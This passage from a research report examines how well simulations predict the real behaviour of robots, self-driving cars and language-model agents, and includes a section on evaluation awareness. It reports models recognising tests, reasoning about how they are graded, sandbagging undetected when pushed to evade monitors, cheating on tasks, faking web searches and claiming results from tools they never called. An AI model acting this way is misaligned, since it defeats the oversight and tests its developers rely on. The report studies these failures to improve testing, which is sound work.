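The same question arises for the real fault at the Vietnamese bank, where the agent missed two people on a sanctions list because a rule dropped the accents from customers' names. A unit test of that rule would have exposed the fault only if the developer knew the correct output. A developer who believed the rule should remove accents would have written a test that expected a name without them, and the faulty rule would have passed.

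An integration test would have been more dependable. A developer could take one person from the sanctions list, enter the name with its Vietnamese accents, and check that the screening process reports a match. The test would not need a simulated customer, and the developer would need to know only that this person is on the list, not how the rule should treat accents.

Tuan and Sanyal's short account does not mention which tests the bank had already run, so readers cannot tell how much the simulation added. The two misses had already happened in shadow mode, so the bank might have noticed them without a simulation if it had compared the agent's results with staff decisions.

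### The experiment still missing

None of these researchers ran unit tests, integration tests, control walkthroughs and simulation against the same faults at equal cost. The experiments all left out walkthroughs, even though a reviewer might notice faults such as missing controls and wrong limits.

Such an experiment could use the retailer's agent. Researchers would plant 100 faults across ten versions of the agent, so that reviewers would not have to walk through 100 versions. The faults would include coding errors, lifted permissions, missing controls, wrong figures in the instructions and weaknesses such as giving in to an insistent customer. The mix of faults would strongly affect the overall result, so the researchers would need to report the results for each kind separately.

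Separate teams would then apply one method each, with the same budget and no knowledge of the faults. Each method would need several teams, because a single skilled team could make its method look better than it is. Another group would spend the simulation budget on a second round of conventional tests, to show whether any extra faults were found because of simulation or just because of more testing.

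Each team would also receive an unaltered version of the agent, to measure how often the team raised false alarms. A person would have to check the reports that matched no planted fault, because some might describe real, previously unknown bugs.

Recording the result for every fault would show how many escaped all the methods, rather than estimating it from average miss rates. Suppose the conventional teams together find 60 of the 100 faults, and simulation finds 15 of the other 40. Simulation has then found 37.5% of the faults that conventional testing missed, with a 95% confidence interval from about 23% to 54%. Even an experiment four times the size of Tuan and Sanyal's would give only a rough answer.

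Equal cost is also hard to define. Most of the cost of simulation is in building the simulator, whereas a walkthrough costs nearly as much the tenth time as the first. Simulation might therefore look expensive if the teams tested only one release of the agent, but cheap if they tested ten with the same simulator, so the researchers would need to report both results.

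## Paired trials of robots and vehicles in simulation and in reality

Ul Haq and colleagues used only a simulated car as their standard, so they couldn't tell whether a real one would have failed in the same places. In paired trials, the tester can check this by running each situation once in simulation and once in reality and comparing the results. With enough pairs, the tester can also calculate how many real trials the simulator can replace.

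### What a real trial is worth with a simulator

Suppose a tester wants to know a robot's average score in real trials. Each paired trial gives a real score *F* and a simulated score *G*. Simulated runs take little time and money, so the tester adds enough of them to know the simulator's long-run average almost exactly.

By chance, the situations in the pairs may be easier than usual. The simulated scores in the pairs will then probably be above the simulator's long-run average, which is a sign that the real scores are too high as well. The tester can subtract a correction:

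estimate = (average of *F* in the pairs) − *β* × (average of *G* in the pairs − long-run average of *G*)

Statisticians call *G* a control variate, and *β* sets the size of the correction. The variance of the estimate measures how much it would change from one set of pairs to another. With *n* pairs, it is:

variance = [Var(*F*) − 2*β* Cov(*F*, *G*) + *β*² Var(*G*)] / *n*

This is lowest when *β* = Cov(*F*, *G*) / Var(*G*). Putting that value into the formula gives:

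variance = (1 − *ρ*²) × Var(*F*) / *n*

Here *ρ* is the correlation between real and simulated scores. Real trials alone would give a variance of Var(*F*)/*n*. Adding simulation reduces this variance by a fraction *ρ*², so each real trial is equivalent to 1/(1 − *ρ*²) real trials without simulation.

| Correlation | Share of real trials saved | What one real trial is worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1% | 1.01 trials |
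| 0.3 | 9% | 1.1 trials |
| 0.5 | 25% | 1.3 trials |
| 0.7 | 49% | 2.0 trials |
| 0.9 | 81% | 5.3 trials |
| 0.99 | 98% | 50 trials |

The simulator's scores must rise and fall with the real ones, but they don't have to be right on average. If they were always 20 points too low, their correlation with the real scores could still be perfect, and the paired trials would correct the error.

High correlation is also much harder to achieve than high agreement. Suppose the retailer had real and simulated results for the same 1,000 refund requests, and each set contained ten wrong payments, five of them on the same requests. The two sets would agree on 99% of the requests, but their correlation would be only about 0.5, so each real request would be worth 1.3 real requests without simulation.

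### Recorded drives and a walking robot

*Sim2Val* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) extended the formula to cases where the number of simulated runs is limited. With *k* extra simulated runs, *ρ*² is multiplied by *k*/(*k* + *n*). So even with a perfect correlation, *n* pairs and *k* extra runs are worth no more than *n* + *k* real trials.

The researchers tested the method on 138 recordings of a self-driving car at intersections, estimating how close the car came, on average, to the nearest other vehicle. A simulator reconstructed each scene from the recording, and the same driving software drove through it again. The real and simulated distances had a correlation of 0.995. With 781 extra simulated scenes, the 138 real ones gave as precise an estimate as 807 real scenes would have given alone. The maximum possible was 919, the total of real and extra simulated scenes, so each extra simulated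 scene added nearly as much precision as a real one would have.

The method reduced the variance much less for a four-legged robot. The researchers measured how closely the robot followed speed commands over two seconds, using 200 pairs and 400 extra simulated runs. The paired results had a correlation of only 0.07, and the variance fell by 0.3%.

They then used 50 of the pairs to train a small program that predicted the real result from the simulated result and the command. This raised the correlation to 0.62, but those 50 pairs could no longer be used in the estimate, and the variance fell by only about 6%. According to the paper, getting the same precision without simulation would have taken 38% more real tests, but that figure leaves out the 50 pairs, and the fall in variance corresponds to about 6% more tests.

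### A robot arm and 120 toy objects

Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, used a related method called prediction-powered inference. Statisticians developed it to combine many machine predictions with a few reliable measurements, for example in sorting pictures of galaxies. The researchers' version for robots, SureSim, works as follows:

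1. Draw situations at random from those the robot should handle, and build a simulated copy of each.
2. Run the robot in all the simulated copies and average its scores.
3. Choose a few of the situations at random and run the robot in those for real as well.
4. In these pairs, subtract each simulated score from the real one and average the differences.
5. Add this average difference to the simulated average.
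6. Calculate a confidence interval that is valid even for a small number of trials.

In one experiment, a robot arm that had learned to put a tomato on a plate had to do the same with about 120 other objects, mostly toy kitchen items. It received partial credit for incomplete attempts, such as picking up an object but failing to release it. In a typical set of 60 pairs of real and simulated runs, the average score was 0.246 in reality and 0.188 in simulation, a difference of 0.058. The average in 700 further simulated runs was 0.174. Adding the difference to this average gives an estimate of about 0.23 for the real average score.

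Simulation narrowed the width of the 90% confidence interval from 0.187 to 0.160, which reduced the number of real trials needed by more than 25%. For a second robot controller, a general-purpose model called π0, the reduction was more than 20%. The intervals for π0 stopped narrowing after about 500 extra simulated runs, because by then nearly all the remaining uncertainty came from the 60 pairs of real and simulated trials.

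Simulation did not help when the researchers left out one difficult starting position. π0 then had an average real score of 0.98, and the correlation between real and simulated scores dropped from 0.59 to −0.05. The differences between the two scores had a variance of 0.029, compared with 0.014 for the real scores alone, so correcting the simulation added more uncertainty than it removed. A control variate would have done less harm, because its *β* falls to about zero when the correlation does, whereas SureSim always adds the full difference.

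The robot model and the simulator were the same in both cases, so the correlation depends on the situations as well as on the simulator. A developer could raise it by including situations so hard that the robot fails both in simulation and in reality. By contrast, an agent that is nearly ready for more autonomy rarely fails, so there is little variation in its real results for a simulator to predict.

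### Why the savings differ

Much of the gap between the two results comes from what the researchers simulated. The driving simulator reconstructed each scene from the recording of the same drive, so the other vehicles were in the right places. Distances also varied widely from scene to scene, with a standard deviation larger than the mean, and the reconstructions preserved these differences. For the robot arm, the researchers had to build a 3D model of each object from a single photograph, and a small error in friction or shape can decide whether a grasp succeeds.

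SureSim's intervals are also stricter. With its correlation of about 0.70, the formula from Luo and colleagues would make 60 pairs equivalent to about 110 real trials, a saving of 45%, compared with just over 25% for SureSim. Much of the difference arises because SureSim's intervals are guaranteed for small samples.

Badithela and colleagues object that the control-variate method can be overconfident because it estimates its own uncertainty from the same few pairs. In their tests on artificial data with a known answer, adding simulated runs sometimes made the intervals miss that answer more often than they should. The figure of 807 drives depends on such an estimate, so it is better evidence of efficiency than of safety.

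Both methods assume that the real and simulated situations are random samples from the same population. But SureSim's extra objects came from online collections and may have differed from the toys. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that companies often favor interesting or dangerous scenes when they collect driving data. Neither method can correct for situations missing from the simulator.

A tester can also save real trials without a simulator. In *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies*, Liao, Cui and colleagues (2026) used a statistical model to choose the most informative trial to run next. In 2,331 real trials of three tasks, this typically saved 20% to 40% of a 100-trial budget compared with choosing at random. The savings are not strictly comparable with SureSim's, because the method aimed to predict performance in each situation, not just the average.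 Still, anyone who finds that a simulator saves 25% of trials should check whether choosing trials better would have saved as many.

### Average performance and rare disasters

An average can hide a rare collision. A car that stays 9.9 metres from other vehicles in every drive has the same average distance as one that stays 10 metres away in 99 drives and hits a vehicle in the hundredth. Luo and colleagues describe their method as only one part of validation and suggest extending it to measures of the worst outcomes.

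In principle, the formulas also work for a crash rate, which is the average of ones (drives with a crash) and zeros (drives without). But if 138 real drives produce no crashes, every real result is zero, and the tester can't calculate a correlation between the real and simulated results. The zero-failure formula then gives an upper bound on the crash rate of about 2% with 95% confidence. More simulation can't tighten that bound unless the tester has other grounds for trusting the simulated crashes.

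Paired trials can test how well a simulator predicts dangerous events if the tester provokes the danger, for example by pulling a soft dummy across a test track in front of the car. Comparing the real and simulated runs would show how well the simulator predicts what happens once a pedestrian steps out. The tester would still need real traffic records to estimate how often pedestrians do so.

### Two simulators that disagreed

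*The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways a simulator can mislead. It creates false confidence if the real car fails where the simulated car succeeded, and a false alarm if the simulated car fails where the real car would succeed. The paper reviews 235 studies of the gap between simulated and real driving. Of these, 132 made direct or matched comparisons, but many covered only one component, such as a camera or radar. Only 61 studies reported more than one kind of measure, such as both sensor detections and vehicle behaviour. Even those did not establish which differences between simulation and reality change the result of a test.

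Simulators can also give different results for the same scenario. In *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic*, Borg, Ben Abdessalem and colleagues (2020) tested a system that warns drivers about pedestrians in two commercial simulators, PreScan and Pro-SiVIC. They used a search program to look for dangerous scenarios in each simulator, then ran those scenarios in the other.

In PreScan, the program found 229 scenarios in which the car hit or nearly hit a pedestrian whom the system had failed to detect. Only 78 of them (34%) were also unsafe in Pro-SiVIC. In most of the others, the car and the pedestrian no longer came close, because the two simulators moved them differently. Of the 236 unsafe scenarios found in Pro-SiVIC, 212 (90%) were also unsafe in PreScan. In both simulators, the system failed at car speeds of 72 km/h or more, but the other conditions under which it failed mostly differed.

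Random scenarios would probably have produced more agreement between the simulators, because a search tends to find cases that depend on one simulator's quirks. The experiment doesn't show which simulator was right, since nobody ran the scenarios with a real car.

One response to disagreement between simulators is to search for failures on which several of them agree. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) found this more effective at exposing such failures than testing in a single simulator. It suggests that differences in how simulators model the vehicle's motion may explain some of the disagreements. The method should reduce false alarms, but it could discard a real failure that only one simulator models properly. Simulators can also share a mistake, so their agreement can't replace real trials.

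### Small cars on a real track

In *Mind the Gap!*, Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2021) ran real trials with the same kind of small car and simulated copy as in their later study of offline tests. They disturbed the camera images in similar ways and let the car drive one lap. They compared 285 combinations of steering network, disturbance and strength. Failures were equally severe in simulation and reality for 58% of the combinations, worse in reality for 27% and worse in simulation for 15%.

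The simulated car completed 86 of the laps without leaving the road, but the real car left it in 25 of those cases (29%). This kind of false confidence matters most when someone must decide whether to approve an agent. With images designed to trick the network, the car performed worse in simulation than in reality in 16 of 36 combinations and never performed worse in reality, perhaps because clean simulated images are easier to manipulate.

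Some of the mismatch had causes other than the simulator. The researchers had trained one version of each network on simulated images and another on real ones, so the two cars did not run exactly the same software. With only one lap per combination, chance also played some part.

The simulation was useful even when its pass or fail result was wrong. Stocco and colleagues measured each network's uncertainty during the simulated laps. If they had repeated only the 42 more uncertain successful laps on the real track, they would have found 21 of the 25 failures that the simulation missed, with about half as many real trials.

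### Simulators that give different results each time

A test is flaky if it sometimes passes and sometimes fails although nothing has changed. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) reported that 1% to 5% of its simulated tests were flaky, and excluded them from its data. *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026) cites a study by Osikowicz and colleagues in which about a third of driving scenarios in CARLA, a widely used simulator, were potentially flaky. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) lists physics calculations, image rendering and concurrent processes among the causes.

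Flakiness limits how many real trials a simulator can replace. If repeated simulated runs of the same scenario correlate at *r* with each other, and their random variation is unrelated to what happens in reality, a single run's correlation with reality can't exceed √*r*. One real trial paired with a simulated run can then replace at most 1/(1 − *r*) real trials without simulation. With *r* = 0.64, the correlation with reality can't exceed 0.8, and a paired trial can replace at most about 2.8 real trials.

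Averaging 20 simulated runs per scenario would raise this limit from 0.8 to about 0.99. Badithela and colleagues similarly averaged 20 simulated runs from slightly different positions for each real starting position. But real results also vary by chance, and extra simulation can't remove that variation.

### From real flights to harder simulated ones

Testers can also start from a recording of a real run. *Simulation-Based Testing and Runtime Monitoring for Autonomous Robotic Systems* (MazraehKhatiri, 2026) describes Surrealist, a program that adjusts a simulated drone test until the simulated flight resembles the log of a real flight, then makes the test harder. The harder tests exposed unsafe flights and crashes.

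ANYbotics, which makes four-legged inspection robots, tried an adapted version of the method for six months. The tests revealed weaknesses in the robot's algorithms that manual testing had missed, and the company made the method a required check before each release. This is good evidence of practical value, although the trial compared the method with the company's manual tests, not with better tests run on a fixed budget.

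A simulator's close match with a recorded flight is evidence of its accuracy only for similar flights. Making the test harder also makes it less like the recorded flight, so testers need to repeat some of the new failures in reality. *Uncovering Failures in Cyber-Physical System State Transitions* (2026) reports that four of six drone faults found in simulation also occurred in field flights. The other two involved the drone's virtual boundary and its emergency behaviour, which the simulator did not reproduce accurately.

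With only six faults, the 95% confidence interval for the share that also occurs in reality runs from about 22% to 96%. Because the check began with failures in simulation, it could reveal false alarms but not real faults that the simulation had missed.

### Simulators learned from video

Many of the newest robot simulators are world models, which are neural networks trained on recordings to predict what the robot's cameras will see after each action. Developers can set up a new scene from a picture instead of building it by hand.

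Researchers usually judge these simulators by how well they rank policies, the programs that control a robot. *GigaWorld-1* (2026) uses the correlation between real and predicted success rates across policies as its main measure. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.983 for six policies, each with 90 matched sessions. Its world model received the policy's sequence of actions as input, so the comparison did not test how a policy would react to images generated by the model.

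The formula needs the correlation across individual trials of one policy, but 0.983 is the correlation between six pairs of averages. Using 0.983 in the formula therefore does not show that one real trial is worth 30. A simulator whose results depended only on which policy was running could rank all six policies correctly and still be useless for predicting a single trial.

A simulator can also rank policies correctly but get their success rates wrong. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Choromanski, Devin and colleagues, 2025) tested eight versions of a Google DeepMind robot policy on 80 combinations of scene and instruction. The simulator ranked the versions accurately, but its success rates were too low. The world models in *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) made tasks too easy, so their success rates were too high.

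*DreamTrue* (2026) describes one way this happens, in which some world models generate videos where a failed grasp ends in success. Its improved model reduced the average error in success rates from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points, though this was measured against another simulator. In *Physical Canvas* (2026), extra training on the physical state of the scene raised the average correlation with real success rates from 0.60 to 0.89.

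A developer choosing the better of two versions needs only a ranking. But the retailer has to know whether its agent's error rate is nearer 1% or 2%, so it would need paired trials to correct the simulated rate.

The correction may also stop working when the agent changes. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) warns that a simulator tuned on familiar policies may be inaccurate for a new one that reaches unfamiliar situations or exploits a flaw in the model. The risk is greater when a robot is trained in simulation, because it can then score highly just by exploiting the simulator's errors (*The Reality Gap in Robotics*, 2025).

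World models may be most useful for dangers that are hard to stage. Choromanski and colleagues used their world model to generate hazardous scenes. The simulated robot touched a person's hand when told to grab a red block quickly, and when told to close a laptop, it did so with scissors inside. The researchers rebuilt these scenes with props, and the real robot behaved in the same unsafe ways.

The simulator's runs lasted only eight seconds each, and objects sometimes appeared from nowhere. The researchers gave examples of confirmed hazards but did not report what share of the predicted hazards proved real. To measure false alarms, they would have to rebuild a random sample of the scenes in which the simulated robot behaved dangerously. They would also need a sample of scenes in which it behaved safely, to measure how often the simulator missed real hazards.

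## How well simulation predicts what language-model agents do in use

A simulation for a language-model agent needs a simulated customer, simulated tools and data, and a judge, meaning whatever decides whether the run failed. Any of these can differ from reality. The agent may also behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested, a problem that the robot and vehicle researchers did not have to consider.

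### Simulated customers

Tau-bench is a widely used set of customer-service tasks for an airline and a retailer. A language model normally plays the customer, following written instructions, for example to book a one-way flight from New York to Seattle. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave the same instructions to 451 people. Three separate groups worked through all 165 tasks, and the researchers compared the results with those of 31 models playing the customer. The customer-service agent was GPT-5.2 throughout.

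The agent succeeded in 63.6% of the tasks with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose models that simulated customers, and succeeded in 77.8% of the tasks with the easiest one. Its failure rate with that model was 22.2% instead of 36.4%, so the simulation missed about two fifths of the failures.

Simulated customers were easier to serve than human ones. Only 1% of GPT-4o's messages were short, compared with 29% of people's, and 49% were polite, compared with 15% of people's. The models tended to give names, email addresses and order numbers all at once, so the agent rarely had to work out what was missing. People used more accusatory language, while several models more often changed their approach politely.

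More capable models do not reliably simulate customers more realistically. Zhou and colleagues combined six measures of resemblance to people into a score from 0 to 100. Groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other, and the best model, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. Four models trained specifically to imitate people or human users scored lower than DeepSeek-V3.1. When the researchers told GPT-5-mini how people differ from models, some of its habits became more human, but its overall score fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

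An average can also hide errors that cancel out. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) selected 18 retail tasks of evenly spread difficulty, judged by five runs of each with a simulated customer. The agent had completed three tasks in no runs, three in one run, and so on up to three in all five. Its average success rate in simulation was therefore 50%, close to the 45.2% it achieved with American participants. But with those participants it succeeded 30.8% of the time on the tasks it had never completed in simulation, and only 39.0% of the time on those it had completed in three runs out of five. Some of this is chance, because an agent with a true success rate of 20% on a task will fail it five times in a row about a third of the time. Still, a retailer that used such a simulation to decide which requests to leave to staff could easily choose the wrong ones.

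The simulation also did not reveal that the agent served some customers worse than others. The agent succeeded in 50.6% of tasks with White speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. Among people aged 55 and over, the rates were 52.1% and 33.4%, though the second rate comes from only 22 participants. Differences between American, Indian, Kenyan and Nigerian participants were not statistically significant.

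Changing the simulated customer can affect the measured success rate as much as changing the agent. Across all 115 tau-bench retail tasks, the same agent succeeded 67.0% of the time when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did.

The people in both studies were also acting, following written instructions with no money at stake. Real customers may therefore be more persistent, and some try to cheat, so the comparisons may understate how much simulated customers differ from the retailer's.

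Errors of this size could reverse the retailer's decision. Human review pays for itself if the agent would wrongly pay more than about 1.56% of requests. Suppose a simulation gives a rate of 1%, and the real rate is 1.64 times as high, as the failure rate was in the tau-bench study. The real rate would then be 1.64%, and the retailer would lose money by dropping the review. The factor for wrong payments could be quite different, since most tau-bench failures are of other kinds. It could well be larger, because a polite, cooperative simulated customer rarely pushes for a refund that the policy forbids.

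Zhou and colleagues recommend testing widely with simulated customers and having people complete a subset of the same tasks, including both easy and hard ones. The retailer could then use the paired-trial formulas to correct the rate it measured in simulation.

### Simulated tools and data

Developers can build a working copy of the order database and payment system, or they can ask a language model to make up each tool's reply, which takes much less effort. *EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) tested how well seven models simulate tools in this way, using 400 tool calls from 167 small software environments. Each model received the stored data, the tool's code and the call, and had to predict the tool's reply and any changes to the data. The researchers compared its answer with the result of running the code.

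The models got the data right at least 99% of the time when the call should have left it alone, but only 10% to 23% of the time when the call should have changed something. When five or more changes were needed, their scores fell to between 3% and 12%, and many answers included no changes.

The replies were often correct even when the data was wrong. Among calls that required three or more changes, four of the models produced exactly the right reply in 50% to 64% of the cases where they got the data wrong. A simulated payment system might similarly reply that it has sent $40 but leave the customer's refund total at zero. If the customer then asked for another $40, the agent would look up the total and see no earlier refund, so it might fail a test that it would have passed with the real system.

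The test was strict because one wrong field made the whole answer wrong. Some fields, such as the time of a transaction, were impossible to predict without running the code. The models also answered without extended reasoning in the main comparison. The retailer can avoid the problem by running its actual code on a copy of its database and using a language model only to simulate the customer, as tau-bench does.

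Simulating a tool is harder when it belongs to another company. *MCP-Persona* (2026) imitates such tools with programs written after exploring how the real ones behave. The paper tests these programs against 50 recorded interactions with 14 tools from Lark, a workplace app, restoring the conditions that existed before each one. Half of the recordings were of failures. The programs' replies were roughly three times as similar to the real ones as those from a simulation that relied on documentation alone, which tended to return generic error messages instead of Lark's own codes. These scores measure similarity of wording, not how often an agent would reach the same result with the simulated tools as with the real ones.

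Even ordinary code can mislead an agent without producing an error. *Intent Drift at SME Scale* (2026) describes four such faults in its own test environment:

- A search in a format the system did not recognise returned no results, so the agent concluded that nobody matched.
- The system ignored misspelled field names, so an agent that thought it had filtered the database received all of it.
- Every request for a portfolio returned the same plausible figures, and the agent could not notice its own mistakes.
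- A broad search always returned the 50 records that best complied with the rules, so the agent could not reach forbidden ones whatever it intended.

The last fault made the agent look safer than it was. The researchers found it by looking for ways the environment might be protecting the agent, not through a failing test. They threw out 51 runs and wrote 15 checks to confirm the repairs.

The harness in the simulation also has to match the one in use. In OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores*, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on a set of interactive puzzles with the official test harness. It scored 38.3% after OpenAI turned on two settings from its own products, one that keeps the model's earlier reasoning and one that condenses long histories. The official test had understated what the model could do in use. If a retailer's test harness had better settings than its live one, the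 test would overstate what its agent could do.

### Deciding whether a run failed

Tau-bench grades each run with a program that compares the final database with the expected one. Zhou and colleagues also asked their participants to judge whether the agent had succeeded. The participants considered it successful in 70.6% of the runs that the program had marked as failures, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of those it had passed. The program was not necessarily wrong in these cases, since a customer may be pleased with a refund that the policy forbids or displeased with a correct refusal. But the retailer cannot treat a passed check as evidence that the customer got what they needed.

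The final data also do not show what steps the agent took. Huo and colleagues argue that many failures are visible only in the agent's trajectory, the full record of its reasoning, tool calls and results. If the refund agent pays the right person without confirming their identity, the database looks the same as if the agent had confirmed it.

*Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) compared a panel of language-model judges with a program that checks which tools an agent called, the details it supplied, the resulting data, and whether the figures in its answer came from the right tools. The experiment used 1,085 pairs of runs, with a wrong but valid detail planted in the first tool call of one run in each pair. The planted mistakes raised the error rate by 22 percentage points, from 52.4% to 74.5%, when the program graded the runs, and by 2.5 points when the panel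 did.

Part of this difference may arise because the program counts mistakes in the details of each call as errors, as well as mistakes in the answer. But these details matter for a refund, because a payment to the wrong account is a failure even if the agent's message to the customer is perfect.

Gurram also found that agents reported results from tools they had never called, in 0% to 42.5% of runs depending on the model. This happened largely because the harness allowed a model to request an action and give its final answer in the same message. Developers could fix this in the harness and confirm the fix with an integration test.

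A rule monitor reads the same record while the agent works and can block an action before it happens. Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues (2026) designed one in *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* for rules about where things may go, the order in which events must happen, and what a text may contain. In their example, an agent obtains a protective medical marking for an aircraft and plans a route across the front line. It then amends the cargo list so that a free-text note mentions ammunition, and sends the aircraft across. Each step looks acceptable alone, but together they break the rules on medical aircraft.

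The monitor tries each action on a copy of the data and carries it out only if it would break no rule. In simulated missions, the monitor stopped every attack with no observed false alarms when it used all three kinds of rule. With only one or two kinds, a substantial share of attacks succeeded. After a refusal, the agent still found a permitted way to finish about four times in five.

The retailer could use a monitor to add up each customer's refunds, which would catch a split refund however the customer persuaded the agent to give it. But a monitor can apply only the rules someone has written, and it cannot check whether a parcel arrived broken. It can also fail if the agent has a tool the monitor does not cover, or if someone can forge the evidence it relies on.

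Language-model judges can assess qualities that are hard to reduce to rules, such as whether the agent explained a refusal clearly, but they have biases. In the tau-bench study, GPT-5.1's overall ratings of the agent were higher than people's by 18% of the rating scale. Developers can correct for this by having people label a sample of runs, but when the agent is good, using a judge saves only a limited amount of labeling. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt proved in 2024 that if the judge is no more accurate than the agent, using its verdicts can at best halve the number of human labels needed.

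Suppose the agent makes 10 wrong payments in 1,000 runs and the judge also makes 10 mistakes. In the best case, the judge flags all 10 wrong payments and 10 correct ones. The correlation between its verdicts and the truth is then about 0.70, so by the paired-trial formula each human label is worth just under two labels without the judge. A judge that made the same number of mistakes but missed some of the wrong payments would save fewer labels.

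How testers define failure can affect the results even more than their choice of judge. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, estimates the length of task a model can complete, measured by how long the task would take a person. According to the technology news site eWeek (2026), the estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. The retailer should likewise decide before testing whether to pass an agent that pays the right refund by a forbidden method.

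### Agents that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI measured it for GPT-5.2 in several ways in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. In one, they showed complete transcripts to a separate copy of the model and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. The copy classified at least 98.9% of the transcripts from each group of traditional tests as tests, but only 5.4% of real ChatGPT conversations. Exam-style questions and requests for a particular file often revealed that a transcript came from a test.

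A model that can identify a test when asked may not recognize one unprompted or behave differently during one. The researchers therefore also searched the model's written reasoning. In tests for scheming, 26.8% of samples included a statement that the model was probably in an alignment test, compared with 0.018% in real use. They also found metagaming, or reasoning about how someone will grade or monitor the model, in 62% to 76% of samples from alignment tests and 0.12% of real conversations. One example published by OpenAI includes reasoning about whether the model's score might depend on certain keywords.

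A model's written reasoning may be becoming a less dependable sign of whether it recognises a test. Forkast reported that the safety group Apollo Research found GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being in an alignment test in 16% of samples, down from 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that the drop is not necessarily good news, because a model can recognise a test without writing that it has.

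According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to put incriminating information in its reasoning. It could also underperform in tests without being detected when OpenAI pushed it to evade the monitors. These findings come largely from tests that told the model to hide, so they show that it can do so but not that it tends to unprompted. Still, reasoning with nothing incriminating in it is weaker evidence of good behavior for Astra than it was for earlier models.

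Evaluation awareness makes a pass weaker evidence that an agent is sound. In the earlier Bayesian example, passing a simulation raised the retailer's confidence that its agent was sound from 60% to 83%. If agents recognised the simulation half the time and always passed when they did, 585 of 600 sound agents would pass instead of 570, and 260 of 400 unsound agents would pass instead of 120. Confidence after a pass would then be 585/845, or 69%. The next table varies the chance of recognition.

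| Chance that the agent recognises the simulation | Sound agents that pass (of 600) | Unsound agents that pass (of 400) | Confidence after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 570 | 120 | 83% |
| 5% | 572 | 134 | 81% |
| 50% | 585 | 260 | 69% |
| 99% | 600 | 397 | 60% |

If an agent recognises 99% of simulated requests as tests, roughly the rate at which GPT-5.2 identified traditional tests when asked, passing the simulation adds almost no assurance. More runs would help only slowly. Of 3,000 runs without a failure, only about 30 would show the agent behaving as it would in use. Those 30 bound its failure rate in use at about 10%, whereas 3,000 such runs would bound it at about 0.1%.

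These figures are a worst case, because recognising a test doesn't give an agent abilities it lacks. An agent that misreads the deadline for returns will probably misread it in a simulation too. The worst case is more realistic for faults the agent is able to avoid, such as skipping an identity check to finish sooner. The retailer should therefore trust a simulation more to test competence than to test whether the agent follows rules when it believes nobody is checking.

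### Tests built from real conversations

Building a test from real use can make it harder to recognise. Williams and colleagues took conversations between users and an earlier ChatGPT model, removed identifying information, and cut each one off after a random user message. The new model then wrote the next reply, and another model checked it for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of these simulated conversations and 5.4% of real ones as tests.

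The refund agent could take over recorded conversations in the same way. If a real customer had already argued for six messages, the agent's reply would show whether it gives in. But the customer was responding to whoever handled the original case, so the method can't show how that customer would have reacted to the new agent.

The method produces a predicted rate that developers can compare with the rate observed after release. For example, OpenAI used conversations with GPT-5.2 to predict that 99.9534% of GPT-5.4's outputs would comply with its harassment policy, which means about 47 violations per 100,000 outputs. Williams and colleagues compared predicted and observed rates for several releases, using about 1.3 million conversations in total. They fixed their main GPT-5.4 predictions before looking at the outcomes, but they had updated the method after the model's release.

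The simulation's predictions were most accurate about whether a rate would rise or fall. Among kinds of misbehaviour whose rate changed at least 1.5-fold, the method predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 comparable cases. OpenAI's older test, which used prompts that had caused trouble before, was correct in seven. Most of the predicted rates were within a factor of two to five of the observed ones.

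Across 60 comparisons, the predicted and observed rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This overstates how well the simulation predicts, because some kinds of misbehaviour are far more common than others and usually remain so. A better test is whether the simulation is more accurate than assuming that each rate will stay the same as for the previous model. It was more accurate for 11 of 20 categories, but no better overall. Among the 11 categories whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, it was more accurate for eight. The simulation was therefore most useful when the new model behaved differently from the old one, which is also when a developer most needs a warning.

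The worst prediction concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic but behaves as if it had searched for something. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the prediction. The main cause was a mismatch between the simulated and real software. With this kind of error separated out, the largest remaining error was a factor of about 2.5. Old conversations therefore predicted new ones fairly well, while the simulation of the surrounding software was less accurate.

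That imitation is harder when agents use many tools. For about 120,000 coding tasks by OpenAI staff, the researchers had a language model simulate the tools. They gave it the original conversation, a copy of the code from that time, examples of past tool replies, and read-only access to network services. A second model, the detector, tried to distinguish simulated work from real work. It mistook simulated work for real work 11.6% of the time when the simulator ran without these resources and 49.5% of the time when it had all of them, which is about the rate expected from guessing. The researchers had refined the simulator against this detector over eight rounds, so a different detector might do better.

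OpenAI has since simulated more than 54,000 such tasks with GPT-6 Astra, which received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol.

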